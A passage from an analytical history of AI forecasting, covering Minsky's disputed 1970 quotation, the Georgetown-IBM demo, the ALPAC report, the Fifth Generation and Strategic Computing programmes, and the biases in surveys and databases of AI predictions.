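His signed and recorded statements from the 1960s are a better guide to what he thought. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime, and that he believed Simon's group agreed. At a panel discussion that year, he said that an IBM 704, the model that had run Rosenblatt's simulation, might match people in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, though he doubted it. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked how long people would have to wait for such machines.

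In his 1967 textbook, Minsky wrote that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm." If a generation is 25 to 30 years, this implies 1992 to 1997, while the Life quotation implies 1973 to 1978. He could have become far more optimistic in the next three years, but the textbook makes it less likely that he gave Darrach those figures with quiet certitude.

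The textbook also undermines part of Minsky's defence. In the 1997 interview he recalled that he had been a realist, and that he agreed with John McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years" of hard work. The oldest version of the remark Muehlhauser found was McCarthy's "five to 500 years" from 1977, which came with an estimate that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". In 1978 a reporter wrote that McCarthy gave the same range for household robots. The first record of Minsky quoting the remark is from 1981.

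This was a stock line by the late 1970s, and it probably reflects what the field had learned from its disappointments, so it isn't good evidence of what either man believed in 1970. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded his Stanford laboratory in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Someone convinced that AI will be mostly solved within a generation doesn't also think it could easily take 400 years.

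McCarthy probably just meant that nobody knew when he said "five to 500" years. But if the range is read as fifty years, multiplied or divided by ten, the central date is 2027, counting from 1977, and that now looks like a good guess.

Minsky probably didn't say "three to eight years", or at least not in the way Darrach reported, but he was still badly overoptimistic. His 1967 forecast is a safer example of his overconfidence, because nobody disputes that he made it.

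### How doubtful quotations become data

Lists of failed predictions rarely make this distinction. The website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes the Life quotation as a falsified forecast with a deadline of 1978, and its main list doesn't mention the denial. It also cuts the words about "compartments of intellect" from the 1967 forecast without marking the cut. Those words were the closest Minsky came to defining success, and they allowed for a few exceptions. The site dates Simon's "any work" forecast to 1965 instead of 1960, which moves its deadline from 1980 to 1985.

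Retellings add further mistakes. *This week in The History of AI*, a blog post that repeats Minsky's supposed prediction, calls the robot "Shakey the Dog". Visionary Marketing (2024) puts reworded phrases from the 1958 Times story in quotation marks and credits the story to "Associated Press International", a garbled name. Muehlhauser went back to the originals but still slightly misquotes Life, writing that the machine "will be able to" educate itself where Darrach's article has "will begin to".

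Most of these errors hardly matter, but a false date can. Four forecasts by I. J. Good from 1959 to 1970, Simon's 1960 forecast and Minsky's 1967 forecast all concern something close to general intelligence, though they describe different machines. If a generation is 30 years and Good's 1965 forecast counts at its full 35, the six horizons are 16, 20, 20, 24, 30 and 35 years, with a median of 22. Adding the Life quotation at its midpoint of five and a half years lowers the median only to 20, but it cuts the shortest horizon from 16 years to five and a half.

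Without the doubtful quotation, there is still good evidence that leading researchers were too optimistic, but much less that they expected human-level machines within a few years. Apart from Darrach's article, the main evidence for such an extreme expectation is Moravec's remark about McCarthy's hopes, published 25 years after the event. Muehlhauser similarly concluded that hype about AI peaked from 1956 to 1973, but that the best-known predictions make the hype look worse than it was.

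Such lists would be selective even if they quoted every prediction accurately. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no forecast of when general intelligence would arrive. Only five of the 65 forecasts in the collection he examined were made by the field's founders before 1971. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions sorts its entries into "falsified" and "open", and has no category for predictions that came true.

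## Predictions made to governments for research money, 1954 to 1993

Government agencies had research budgets to spend, unlike the people who heard Herbert Simon at dinner or read about Minsky in *Life*, and a scientist who wanted their money had a reason to say that results were close. Machine translation was one of the first fields to attract government money on a large scale. American agencies spent about $20 million on it and closely related subjects in roughly ten years, before a critical review ended most of the funding.

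### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University invited reporters to IBM's headquarters in New York to watch a computer translate Russian into English. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, had organised the interpreting at the Nuremberg trials. He had gone to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and come away convinced. The system he showed had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, counting stems and endings separately (Hutchins, *The first public demonstration of machine translation*).

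The rules used numbered tags. The Russian word *o*, for example, can mean "about" or "of". Its dictionary entry carried a tag that sent the machine back to look for either tag 241, which selected "about", or tag 242, which selected "of". The entry for *nauka*, "science", carried 242, so the machine printed "science of". The rules let the machine check only neighbouring words and choose between only two translations.

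Dostert's team chose more than sixty sentences to suit these limits. Most were short statements about chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes", and none was a question or contained a negative. The newspapers preferred the few general sentences, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech", but the team had written dictionary entries specifically to translate those.

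Dostert told the reporters that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. But he said that in "five, perhaps three, years" electronic translation might well be an accomplished fact in important areas of several languages. His words came from IBM's press release, which many newspapers copied, so the forecast is much better documented than Minsky's in *Life*. Some reporters still exaggerated it. The Christian Science Monitor wrote that IBM and Georgetown expected machines to translate all languages "with equal aplomb" within a few years.

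The forecast depended on how many rules a larger system would need. Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported that Dostert thought scientific and technical writing might need as many as 100. He told journalists that 100 rules would cover 20,000 words, which was 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary with only about 17 times its rules. The demonstration couldn't test this assumption, because the team had fitted the sentences and the rules to each other.

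Hutchins thinks attracting money was probably more important to Dostert than proving a scientific point. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), whose director was a friend of Dostert's, did pay for a large project at Georgetown, at first through the National Science Foundation. But the CIA had been discussing a translating machine with scientists since 1951, and Georgetown's first grant came in June 1956, almost two and a half years after the demonstration. The forecast may have helped Georgetown get a larger share of money the agency already wanted to spend. The new team studied the coding from the 1954 demonstration for a few months and then abandoned it.

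### What Congress heard in 1960

Dostert's five years ended in January 1959 without a working system. In May 1960 a House subcommittee heard four days of evidence on machine translation. Most of the witnesses ran or funded research programmes, so if requests for money reliably shortened timelines, one would expect these witnesses to have given short ones.

Most witnesses before the House Committee on Science and Astronautics said it was very difficult to give a date for mechanical translation. The committee's report, *Research on Mechanical Translation* (1960), recorded only one optimistic estimate, which was for some time in 1961. That estimate probably came from the Air Force, which planned to demonstrate a complete system by autumn 1961. The system would combine an automatic print reader with a 550,000-word dictionary stored on a glass disc.

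The first scientist to testify was Victor Yngve, who led the machine translation research at MIT. In *Mechanical Translation Research* (Yngve, 1960), he said twice that he knew of no existing or proposed system that could produce adequate translations "in the next few years". By "adequate" he meant competitive with a human translator's work, and he doubted that any machine was yet even 50% accurate.

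Yngve also warned the committee against accepting 95% accuracy, because the errors might fall on the passages that contained something new. He imagined a post office that sent every letter marked "Washington" to the capital if it was mailed east of the Mississippi, and to the state if it was mailed west. The rule would usually work, but nobody in Washington, Iowa, would get any mail. Anthony Oettinger of Harvard warned that a machine could already produce "beautiful, smooth-looking translations" by storing a single English equivalent for each Russian word. Readers would trust the result because it was good English and have no way to see the errors.

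This caution may have been partly self-interested. Yngve's group did basic research on grammar, and if no machine could translate properly, the natural conclusion was that the government should pay for more basic research. His testimony was right about the next few years, but it also helped his programme, much as Dostert's optimism helped Georgetown's.

Dostert was the more hopeful witness. He pointed out that human translation offices revise their work too, so the need for revision didn't make a machine's output worthless. He also told the committee that between 700 and 1,000 Soviet specialists were working on about 50 languages and the Soviet system was already operating for some of them. The CIA's witness agreed that the Soviet programme was larger than the American one, but said a shortage of computer time had limited its practical results.

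The Soviet programme had begun partly because of Dostert's Georgetown-IBM experiment. Soviet experts wrote in 1956 that they had started work on the basis of information about it. The size of the Soviet programme then became an argument for spending more in America. Witnesses before Congress have made similar arguments about China since 2016.

### Bar-Hillel's box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made the best-known technical objection in a 1960 survey of the field, where he argued that fully automatic translation of high quality was impossible and therefore the wrong goal. He had become the first full-time researcher in machine translation in 1951, at MIT, and had organised the conference that converted Dostert.

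Bar-Hillel's example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," written about a toy box that a child had looked for and found. An English reader knows that this pen must be a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A machine could not select this meaning using rules about neighbouring words, like the six at Georgetown. It would need information about the usual sizes of boxes and pens, and many other facts about the world. Bar-Hillel thought the idea of giving a machine all of these facts was absurd, and recommended that machines and human translators share the work instead.

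For about sixty years, Bar-Hillel's argument was a much better guide than Dostert's forecast, but it was wrong about what machines could ever do. Language models have learned from enormous quantities of text the kind of knowledge he thought nobody could supply, and they now translate his sentence correctly.

Officials could have known about these doubts. The House report says the Navy was funding research "of a general critical nature" at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, where Bar-Hillel taught. But Hutchins writes that the field generally accepted Bar-Hillel's argument only after a government review reached a similar conclusion in 1966.

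### The ALPAC report

In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, at the request of the agencies funding machine translation research. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Labs, had questioned Minsky at the 1961 panel. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that there was no immediate prospect of it.

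The committee had evidence on how readable machine translations were, how long they took to correct and what they cost. In one study, people who read unedited machine translations of Russian physics papers took 21% longer than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. When 23 translators corrected a machine's output, they averaged 8.7 words a minute, the same as when they translated from scratch. Georgetown had tried to produce useful machine translations in 1962, but they needed so much editing that they cost more than human translations and took slightly longer.

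The Air Force had a translation machine in service by 1964, with people correcting its output. An average document took 109 days, and the translation cost $36 per thousand Russian words, compared with $33 from outside contractors. ALPAC also questioned whether the country needed such a machine. One government translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

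To show how little machine translation had progressed, ALPAC printed passages from four then-current systems beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration. The newer systems had tried to translate a real article on space biology. One turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets", and another turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". The 1954 sentences were much easier to read, and the committee called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

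Hutchins objects that this comparison was unfair, because Dostert's team had designed the 1954 system for a small range of sentences. He is right, so the demonstration probably hurt the field twice, first by raising expectations that nobody could meet, and again twelve years later by making honest attempts at a harder task look like a decline.

ALPAC's members had interests of their own. They included Oettinger, whose Harvard group did research on machine translation, and a computational linguist at the RAND Corporation. In a statement accompanying the report, Pierce recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, which was more than the roughly $2 million a year that had gone to machine translation and related work. The review thus discouraged machine translation research while making a case for funding a related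 field, though this doesn't discredit the committee's measurements.

### Whether the optimists got more

ALPAC and the House committee printed accounts that let readers compare what four research leaders told Congress in 1960 with the money their groups received. The IBM figure comes from the House report and counts only Air Force contracts. The other three come from ALPAC and may omit some military money.

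| Group | What its leader told Congress | Recorded federal money |
|---|---|---|
| IBM (Gilbert King) | Dictionary lookup was far enough along to consider a national translation centre | $1.8 million by 1960 |
| Georgetown (Dostert) | Machine translations were useful if people revised them | $1.7 million, 1956 to 1963 |
| Harvard (Oettinger) | Nobody could yet say much that was correct about handling meaning | $1.3 million, 1958 to 1964 |
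| MIT (Yngve) | No adequate system in the next few years | $0.9 million, 1954 to 1964 |

The two most hopeful groups received more money, but the cautious ones were also well funded, and Yngve told Congress that he knew of no sensible proposal that had gone without support for long. Four groups are too few to show that optimism caused the difference, which could also reflect their expenses. IBM was building expensive equipment, while Yngve's linguists mainly needed salaries and computer time. The pattern is a little clearer among the agencies. The Air Force, which had the nearest target date, had spent $3.4 million of the agencies' $4.9 million total before the 1960 budget year.

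For years, nobody could easily check the claims. Most reporters in 1954 had relied on the press release. In 1960 an Air Force witness told Congress that there was no objective measure of translation quality, and ALPAC found that the government still had no reliable one. An agency could count the words in a dictionary or measure the speed of a printer, but it could not tell from either number whether a chemist could use the translation.

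The Georgetown group lost funding first. ALPAC's accounts show no CIA money for it after March 1963, while Harvard and MIT received new grants the following year. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that ALPAC was too sceptical to advocate further spending on machine translation research. Hutchins wrote in *ALPAC* (1996) that the committee's report ended substantial American funding of the field for some twenty years and made an interest in the subject "almost shameful". The loss fell on people who had warned against early promises as well as on those who had made them. A researcher who made a rash forecast would therefore keep most of the benefit and bear only part of the loss.

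### Dartmouth, Stanford and an admission

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM asked the Rockefeller Foundation, a private funder, for $13,500 to hold a summer study at Dartmouth College. Their proposal, which gave artificial intelligence its name, listed problems that included getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a summer.

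The Rockefeller Foundation gave the organizers of the Dartmouth workshop $7,500, limiting its loss by funding only part of their request. Participants came and went during the summer of 1956 and made no joint breakthrough, though Newell and Simon brought the Logic Theorist, which they had already written. The workshop proposal was overconfident, but it promised an advance rather than a finished machine.

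Moravec attributed a far bolder aim to McCarthy's Stanford laboratory, which was to build a fully intelligent machine by 1973. But he only came to Stanford as a student in the 1970s, after McCarthy had founded the laboratory. In the sentence Muehlhauser quotes, Moravec calls the goal "then-plausible" and describes what McCarthy hoped to do. He doesn't say that McCarthy promised this to the Defense Department's research agency, which funded the laboratory, so the sentence is weak evidence of what McCarthy told the agency.

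Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, gave better evidence about funding in a 1982 interview with *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser also quotes. When money for AI was hard to get, Winston said, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He had no obvious reason to invent this admission, which he made while warning that another fashion for AI would end in another disappointment.

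In the quotation, Winston doesn't specify which claims were exaggerated or by how much. His account also doesn't fit the public record well. He linked exaggeration to scarce money, but the leading American laboratories had generous military funding for much of the peak in public hype. After British and American funders cut their support around 1973, few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect. Perhaps Winston was thinking of claims in research proposals, which the public seldom saw.

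### Japan's Fifth Generation

The promises had changed by the early 1980s, when companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to a narrow task. One such system helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of these years was mostly about such products, not HLMI. He knows of only three forecasts of anything like HLMI published between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolated from the growth of computer power.

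Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, and work began in 1982. It was a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason by logic, using many processors at once. The planners wanted a machine that could make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second. An inference is a single step, such as concluding from two facts that a third is true. They also wanted people to talk to computers in ordinary language. Their target for translation was a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy, with people doing the remaining 10%.

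The best-known account in English was *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped invent expert systems, and Pamela McCorduck, the historian who later wrote about Simon. They argued that Japan could come to dominate the computer industry and that the United States needed a national effort of its own. Feigenbaum gave Congress the same warning that year.

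Feigenbaum knew the technology as well as anyone, but he had also co-founded two companies that sold it. The book's central forecast was about Japan's progress, which was convenient for an American researcher. The warning would look wise if Japan succeeded, and if Japan failed after America had spent the money, nobody could easily show that the spending had been unnecessary.

Governments and companies responded. American computer firms formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. The British government, which had ended support for AI at all but two universities after a critical report in 1973, began funding it again. In October 1983 the US Defense Department's research agency, by then called DARPA, published a plan to spend $600 million in the first five years of what became the Strategic Computing Initiative.

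### Strategic Computing and the end of both projects

DARPA's plan was unusual because it had a timetable. The agency promised three military applications: a vehicle that drove itself, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Anyone could check the vehicle's progress against the plan, which called for it to follow a road in 1985, avoid obstacles on the road soon afterwards, and cross open country before the end of the decade.

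The first results were respectable. In May 1985 the vehicle, a large box on eight wheels, drove itself along about a kilometre of road at roughly walking pace. By 1987 it had reached about 20 kilometres an hour. But changes in light and shadow disrupted its vision system, and it was much too slow to be useful on a battlefield. DARPA stopped the demonstrations before the decade was over. In 2005, about fifteen years after the plan's date for cross-country driving, robot cars finally completed a long desert course in a DARPA race.

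Other parts of Strategic Computing did better. DARPA also funded speech research at Carnegie Mellon University, where by 1988 a system called Sphinx could recognise continuous speech from unfamiliar speakers, with a vocabulary of about a thousand words. In the standard account of the programme, the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put its total cost at about $1 billion by 1993 and conclude that it produced useful technology but never the machine intelligence it was meant to produce.

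Many American researchers were uneasy about the promises while the funding was still coming in. At a conference panel in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale warned his colleagues that expectations might be too high and that this could "eventually result in disaster". He called the danger an "AI winter", which became the common name for it. Researchers also voiced doubts in public. Minsky told *Fortune* the same year that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques, which cheaper computers had made practical.

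Japan's project reached its planned end in 1992. Its parallel machines nearly reached the lower end of the speed target, but the project hadn't produced computers that could hold a conversation or translate reliably. Ordinary computers had also improved so quickly that few companies wanted the special ones. In the New York Times that June, Andrew Pollack put the cost at more than $400 million. The ministry offered the software free to anyone.

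Pollack also reported that some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the project's scope and the threat it posed, in order to get more research money from Washington. This is weaker evidence than Winston's account, because the scientists were anonymous, were talking about other people, and spoke eleven years after the announcement, when the project had clearly failed. But the two accounts support each other, and both come from people who had little to gain by embarrassing their own field.

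Kazuhiro Fuchi, the project's director, told Pollack that outsiders had exaggerated its aims from the beginning and that it now seemed to have failed by their standards. He had a point, because his institute had concentrated on logic programming and parallel hardware, while much of the foreign excitement was about thinking machines. But the translation target was in the Japanese planners' own published report.

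In the late 1980s, companies that sold expert systems struggled, and DARPA cut its spending on AI, which hurt researchers who depended on its funding. Feigenbaum fared much better. He shared the 1994 Turing Award for his work on large AI systems and became chief scientist of the US Air Force the same year.

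## Public statements and surveys compared, 1972 to 2015

The grant applicants, conference speakers and magazine interviewees of the 1950s and 1960s mostly chose to make their predictions, so checking whether their dates were typical required asking colleagues who had not made public predictions. Donald Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University, reported the first such survey. Muehlhauser knows of no other survey of experts on human-level AI until 2005.

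### Michie's poll of 1972

*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), published in *Nature*, described a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Asked how many years would pass before computers showed intelligence "at adult human level", about 27% of those who answered said 20 years or less, 32% said between 20 and 50, and 42% said more than 50.

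Simon, Good and Minsky made six forecasts of something like general intelligence between 1959 and 1970, with a median horizon of about 22 years. The median answer in Michie's poll was 50 years. More than a quarter of the people polled also thought 20 years would be enough, so the three forecasters belonged to a sizeable minority, which did most of the public predicting. Differences in who predicted publicly could therefore explain most of the contrast without anyone having exaggerated, even if we include *Life* magazine's disputed quotation from Minsky.

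The 28-year gap is approximate. Katja Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the poll seems to have offered only five answers, with nothing between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected a wait of 35 years may have chosen 50. If the views of those who chose 50 were spread evenly from 20 to 50, the median would be about 42 years. Most of the famous forecasts were also made several years before the poll, and the field had suffered disappointments in between, including the ALPAC report. The fairest single comparison is with Good's 1970 forecast, with a horizon of 24 years.

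The shares are slightly uncertain because *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) lists the values on Michie's graph as percentages, but they add up to only 62. The values are probably numbers of people, which would make the split 29%, 31% and 40% and hardly change the result.

AI Impacts couldn't tell from the article whether Michie had run the poll himself. The archives suggest that he at least wrote the questions. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) found that Michie had given the same survey to participants at a small meeting he organised on Lake Como in June 1972, with one copy for the first day and another for the last. Michie's funding was in danger at the time. The mathematician James Lighthill was reviewing British AI research for the government and wanted to move money away from robotics, including Michie's work.

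Michie thus had a strong motive to publish encouraging dates, but he printed a graph on which the most common answer was "more than 50 years" and wrote that there was no objective basis for forecasting. He was more hopeful about his own kind of research. He thought complete working models of an intelligent system, "at the most primitive level", were "not very far off", but he gave no date for them and set aside the question of how long they would take to approach human performance. A researcher seeking funding could reasonably write this without misrepresenting his views.

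The 27% had turned out to be wrong by 1992. The median answer was 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so most respondents forecast much better than the people whose predictions became famous.

### The database of 95 predictions

Around 2012 the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search for published predictions about AI. They found 257, going back to 1950, and 95 of these gave a date for something like human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute analysed the collection. Their 2012 paper, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, became a common source for the claim that AI is always about twenty years away.

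Armstrong's post *AI timeline prediction data*, which released the database, gives his rules for turning each prediction into a single year. He took the midpoint if someone gave a range, and the stated year if someone gave it a 50% chance. If someone predicted only partial AI, or only superintelligent AI, he used the date without adjusting it. The database includes his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he counted as non-expert and said he no longer stood by.

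These rules leave room for judgment. A prediction of "within forty years" has a horizon of 40 years if it is read as a deadline, but 20 if it is read as a range starting now and the midpoint is used. Armstrong decided such cases by reading extracts from the sources, and invited others to make their own estimates.

The most common forecast horizons were between 16 and 25 years. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 fell in this range, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. One popular explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem relevant, but too far away for anyone to prove the forecast wrong during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala considered the cluster only weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

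They also tested whether people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them. They could estimate life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these named a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The hope of being saved therefore doesn't seem to explain many of the dates.

Forecasters can honestly keep predicting that AI is about twenty years away. Suppose someone thinks that AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any year, if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after 23 years is 0.97²³, or about one half, so this person's median arrival date is 23 years away. If ten years pass without AI or other relevant news, the median is still 23 years away. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* says that sensible expectations can behave like this, but counts an unchanging horizon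 as some evidence that forecasters aren't learning much from events.

Armstrong and Sotala's most pessimistic argument used the 15 predictions that had already failed. These had horizons distributed much like those of the other predictions, which suggested that recent predictions were likely to fail too. AI Impacts objected that failed predictions will tend to have short horizons even if forecasters never change their habits. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By the end of 2010, all three ten-year predictions have failed, but only two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. If the failed predictions instead have horizons like those of the whole collection, the older forecasters probably had different habits from the newer ones, so their failures are a poorer guide to the future than Armstrong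 and Sotala thought.

### A misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace discovered the mistake after noticing that the published data had no column for whether a person was an expert (*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, 2016).

The spreadsheet had a column headed "expert authority", one of eight that recorded how someone had reached a prediction, such as by a model or a philosophical argument. The label seems to have covered experts who relied on their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. An AI researcher who gave reasons would therefore count as a non-expert. The column had 62 entries, which left 33 predictions without one, and these counts exactly match the sizes of the two groups in the paper. Both authors agreed that the finding rested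 on a mistake.

Five people, including Good, Moravec and Kurzweil, were in both the expert and non-expert groups because they had made several predictions and justified them differently. Brad Darrach, the *Life* reporter who wrote about Shakey, was in the expert group, while Ben Goertzel, who works on AGI, was in the non-expert group. Grace thought only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, but this was enough to make the result poor evidence about experts.

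Armstrong then compared four groups of forecasters, as classified by AI Impacts. The table's last column gives the median dates for predictions made since 2000, from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
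| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups look quite different, but they are very small. The percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions. If those sizes are right, the 13% for "others" is a single prediction, and 7 of 13 AGI researchers and 6 of 22 other AI researchers named dates 10 to 25 years away. If these two groups of researchers thought alike, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still appear by chance about one time in nine.

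The corrected data are therefore stronger evidence against the original claim than for a new one. They do suggest that a journalist will hear an earlier date from an AGI specialist than from another AI researcher. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the most optimistic members of the two groups were only about five years apart, while the least optimistic were at least sixty years apart. The groups thus disagree mostly about whether AI might take a very long time.

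### Why early dates might be overrepresented

The five publication biases that AI Impacts proposes don't all have the same effect on a median.

People tend to state beliefs that others reject. This may widen the spread of predictions without moving the median much, since it favours very late dates as well as very early ones. As an example of the tendency, AI Impacts notes that "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work".

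People and publishers pay more attention to events that seem close, which pushes the median prediction only earlier. This effect should be strongest for books and articles, which take a lot of effort to write, and weakest when an interviewer asks everyone the same question.

Compilers can also skew a dataset by recording only one side of a disagreement. The original database listed only Kurzweil's side of his bet with Kapor about the Turing test, although the bet is worded as Kapor's prediction. To capture both sides, AI Impacts gave each statement up to two dates: a year by which the speaker implied that AI was more likely than not, and a year until which the speaker implied that it was less likely than not. It recorded 2029 as the first kind of date for Kurzweil and the second kind for Kapor. Across the edited database, the median was 2037 for the first kind and 2033 for the second.

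Some people never state a prediction publicly because the date they expect is later than the period under discussion. A survey can collect these predictions because everyone surveyed is asked the question, whereas better records of public statements can't recover them.

The remaining bias, which arises because the field attracts optimists, affects surveys as well as statements. AI Impacts reasons that this bias is probably no larger than the gaps between the groups' predictions, since some of each gap may reflect real knowledge. That would make it at most about two decades for AGI researchers compared with other AI researchers. It strongly affects the public record because AGI researchers speak so often. They made 13 of the 41 statements since 2000 in the database, though they were a small part of the field.

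### Seven comparisons

To measure the combined effect, AI Impacts first cleaned the database. Michie's whole poll was listed in the original as a single prediction, and apparently listed again under another name. AI Impacts removed such survey results, along with duplicates and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added some missing predictions, bringing the total to 65.

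It then matched the statements with surveys of roughly similar people. These included Bainbridge's 2005 poll of 26 technologists, audience votes at AI@50 (a 2006 conference at Dartmouth), and Bruce Klein's 2007 poll of his blog's readers. Researchers had also questioned people at a 2009 AGI conference (AGI-09) and a 2011 Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) conference. Alexander Kruel had interviewed AI researchers and others in 2011 and 2012.

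| Survey | Median in survey | Median in similar statements | Survey later by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge | 2085 | 2062 | 23 years |
| AI@50 | 2056 | 2051 to 2062 | Within range |
| Klein | 2050 | 2030 to 2062 | Within range |
| AGI-09 | 2040 | 2033 | 7 years |
| FHI | 2050 | 2033 to 2062 | Within range |
| Kruel, AI researchers | 2062 | 2051 | 11 years |
| Kruel, AGI researchers | 2031 | 2033 | −2 years |

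AI Impacts put the dates predicted in surveys zero to two decades later than those in public statements, or about one decade later, and on another page estimated the difference in medians at less than a decade. The four comparisons that give a single number average just under ten years.

That average depends heavily on Bainbridge's survey, and the figure of 2062 for similar statements is doubtful. It is supposed to represent "others" (people who are neither AI researchers nor futurists), but the same page gives 2101 as the median for others since 2000. With 2101, the date from Bainbridge's technologists would be 16 years earlier than the date from public statements, instead of 23 years later, and the average of the four comparisons would fall to zero. The category had only six predictions from those years, so one more could move either median by decades.

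### Errors in both directions

AI Impacts called its comparison rough and made little effort to control for other differences. Several of those differences would make the real gap larger than it seems. A survey asks people for their median or most likely year, but a public speaker may be answering a question about a later year. If someone says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000, AI Impacts records 3000, even if the speaker expects it in 2040.

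The 2056 figure for AI@50 is also too early. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished votes, in which 41% of the audience said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence and another 41% said they never would. The median voter therefore chose "more than 50 years", and 2056 is only the earliest date consistent with that answer.

Differences in timing may also exaggerate the gap. The statements came from many different years, whereas each survey took place at one time. A researcher who always expects AI in 35 years would predict 2035 if asked in 2000 and 2047 if asked in 2012. If the first prediction is a public statement and the second is a survey answer, AI Impacts will find a twelve-year gap between venues even though the researcher's horizon never changed.

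The choice of definition can move the result in either direction. The 21 people who answered the AGI-09 survey gave a median of 2040 for passing the Turing test, 2030 for passing the school exams of a nine-year-old, and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel prize. AI Impacts used 2040, but the school exam date would have put the survey three years earlier than the statements, and the Nobel prize date would have put it twelve years later.

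The two sides of the comparison also overlap. Kruel asked people much the same questions and published the answers under their names, so AI Impacts counted his interviews as both surveys and statements. According to Muehlhauser, these interviews supplied 23 of the 65 predictions in the edited database. Another 18 came from a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s. MIRI had paid for the original search, and one of MIRI's founders belonged to that circle. Muehlhauser suspected that collectors with other contacts, for example in machine learning, might have found quite different predictions. This bias comes from who collected the predictions, so it would exist even if every kind of researcher spoke in public equally often.

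Most of the surveys also fell short of the ideal, an anonymous poll of ordinary AI researchers. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, noted that the participants in most of them either were not mainly AI scientists or were enthusiasts for human-level AI.

Müller and Bostrom's survey, from 2012 and 2013, asked when there would be a 50% chance of machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They called this HLMI, but later surveys used a more demanding definition, which requires machines to do every task. The median among 29 of the most-cited AI researchers was 2050, about the same as the 2051 in public statements by AI researchers. Among people who had attended AGI conferences it was 2040, seven years later than in public statements by AGI researchers. These comparisons suggest that the gap between surveys and public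 statements is less than a decade, and there may be no gap at all.

People also select themselves into surveys. About 65% of the AGI conference participants replied to Müller and Bostrom, compared with 29% of the most-cited researchers and 10% of the members of a Greek AI association. The AGI participants made up 72 of the 170 responses, and their median of 2040 was also the median for the whole survey. A reader who saw only the overall median could easily mistake it for the view of the field.

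### Selection and shading together

AI Impacts attributed the gap to publication biases because it knew of no other reason for surveys and statements to differ. The incentives that Jessica Taylor described in 2019 would be another reason, because researchers who shade their public predictions add to the same gap. Comparing the two groups' medians can't separate the effect of shading from that of selective publication.

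Opposing effects could also offset each other. If selection makes public dates ten years too early, but speakers who fear looking like alarmists add six years to their private estimates, the measured gap will be only four years. The small average difference bounds the net effect of venue on these medians, but it is little evidence about any particular speaker. Most of the statements also came from before companies were raising billions of dollars to build AGI.

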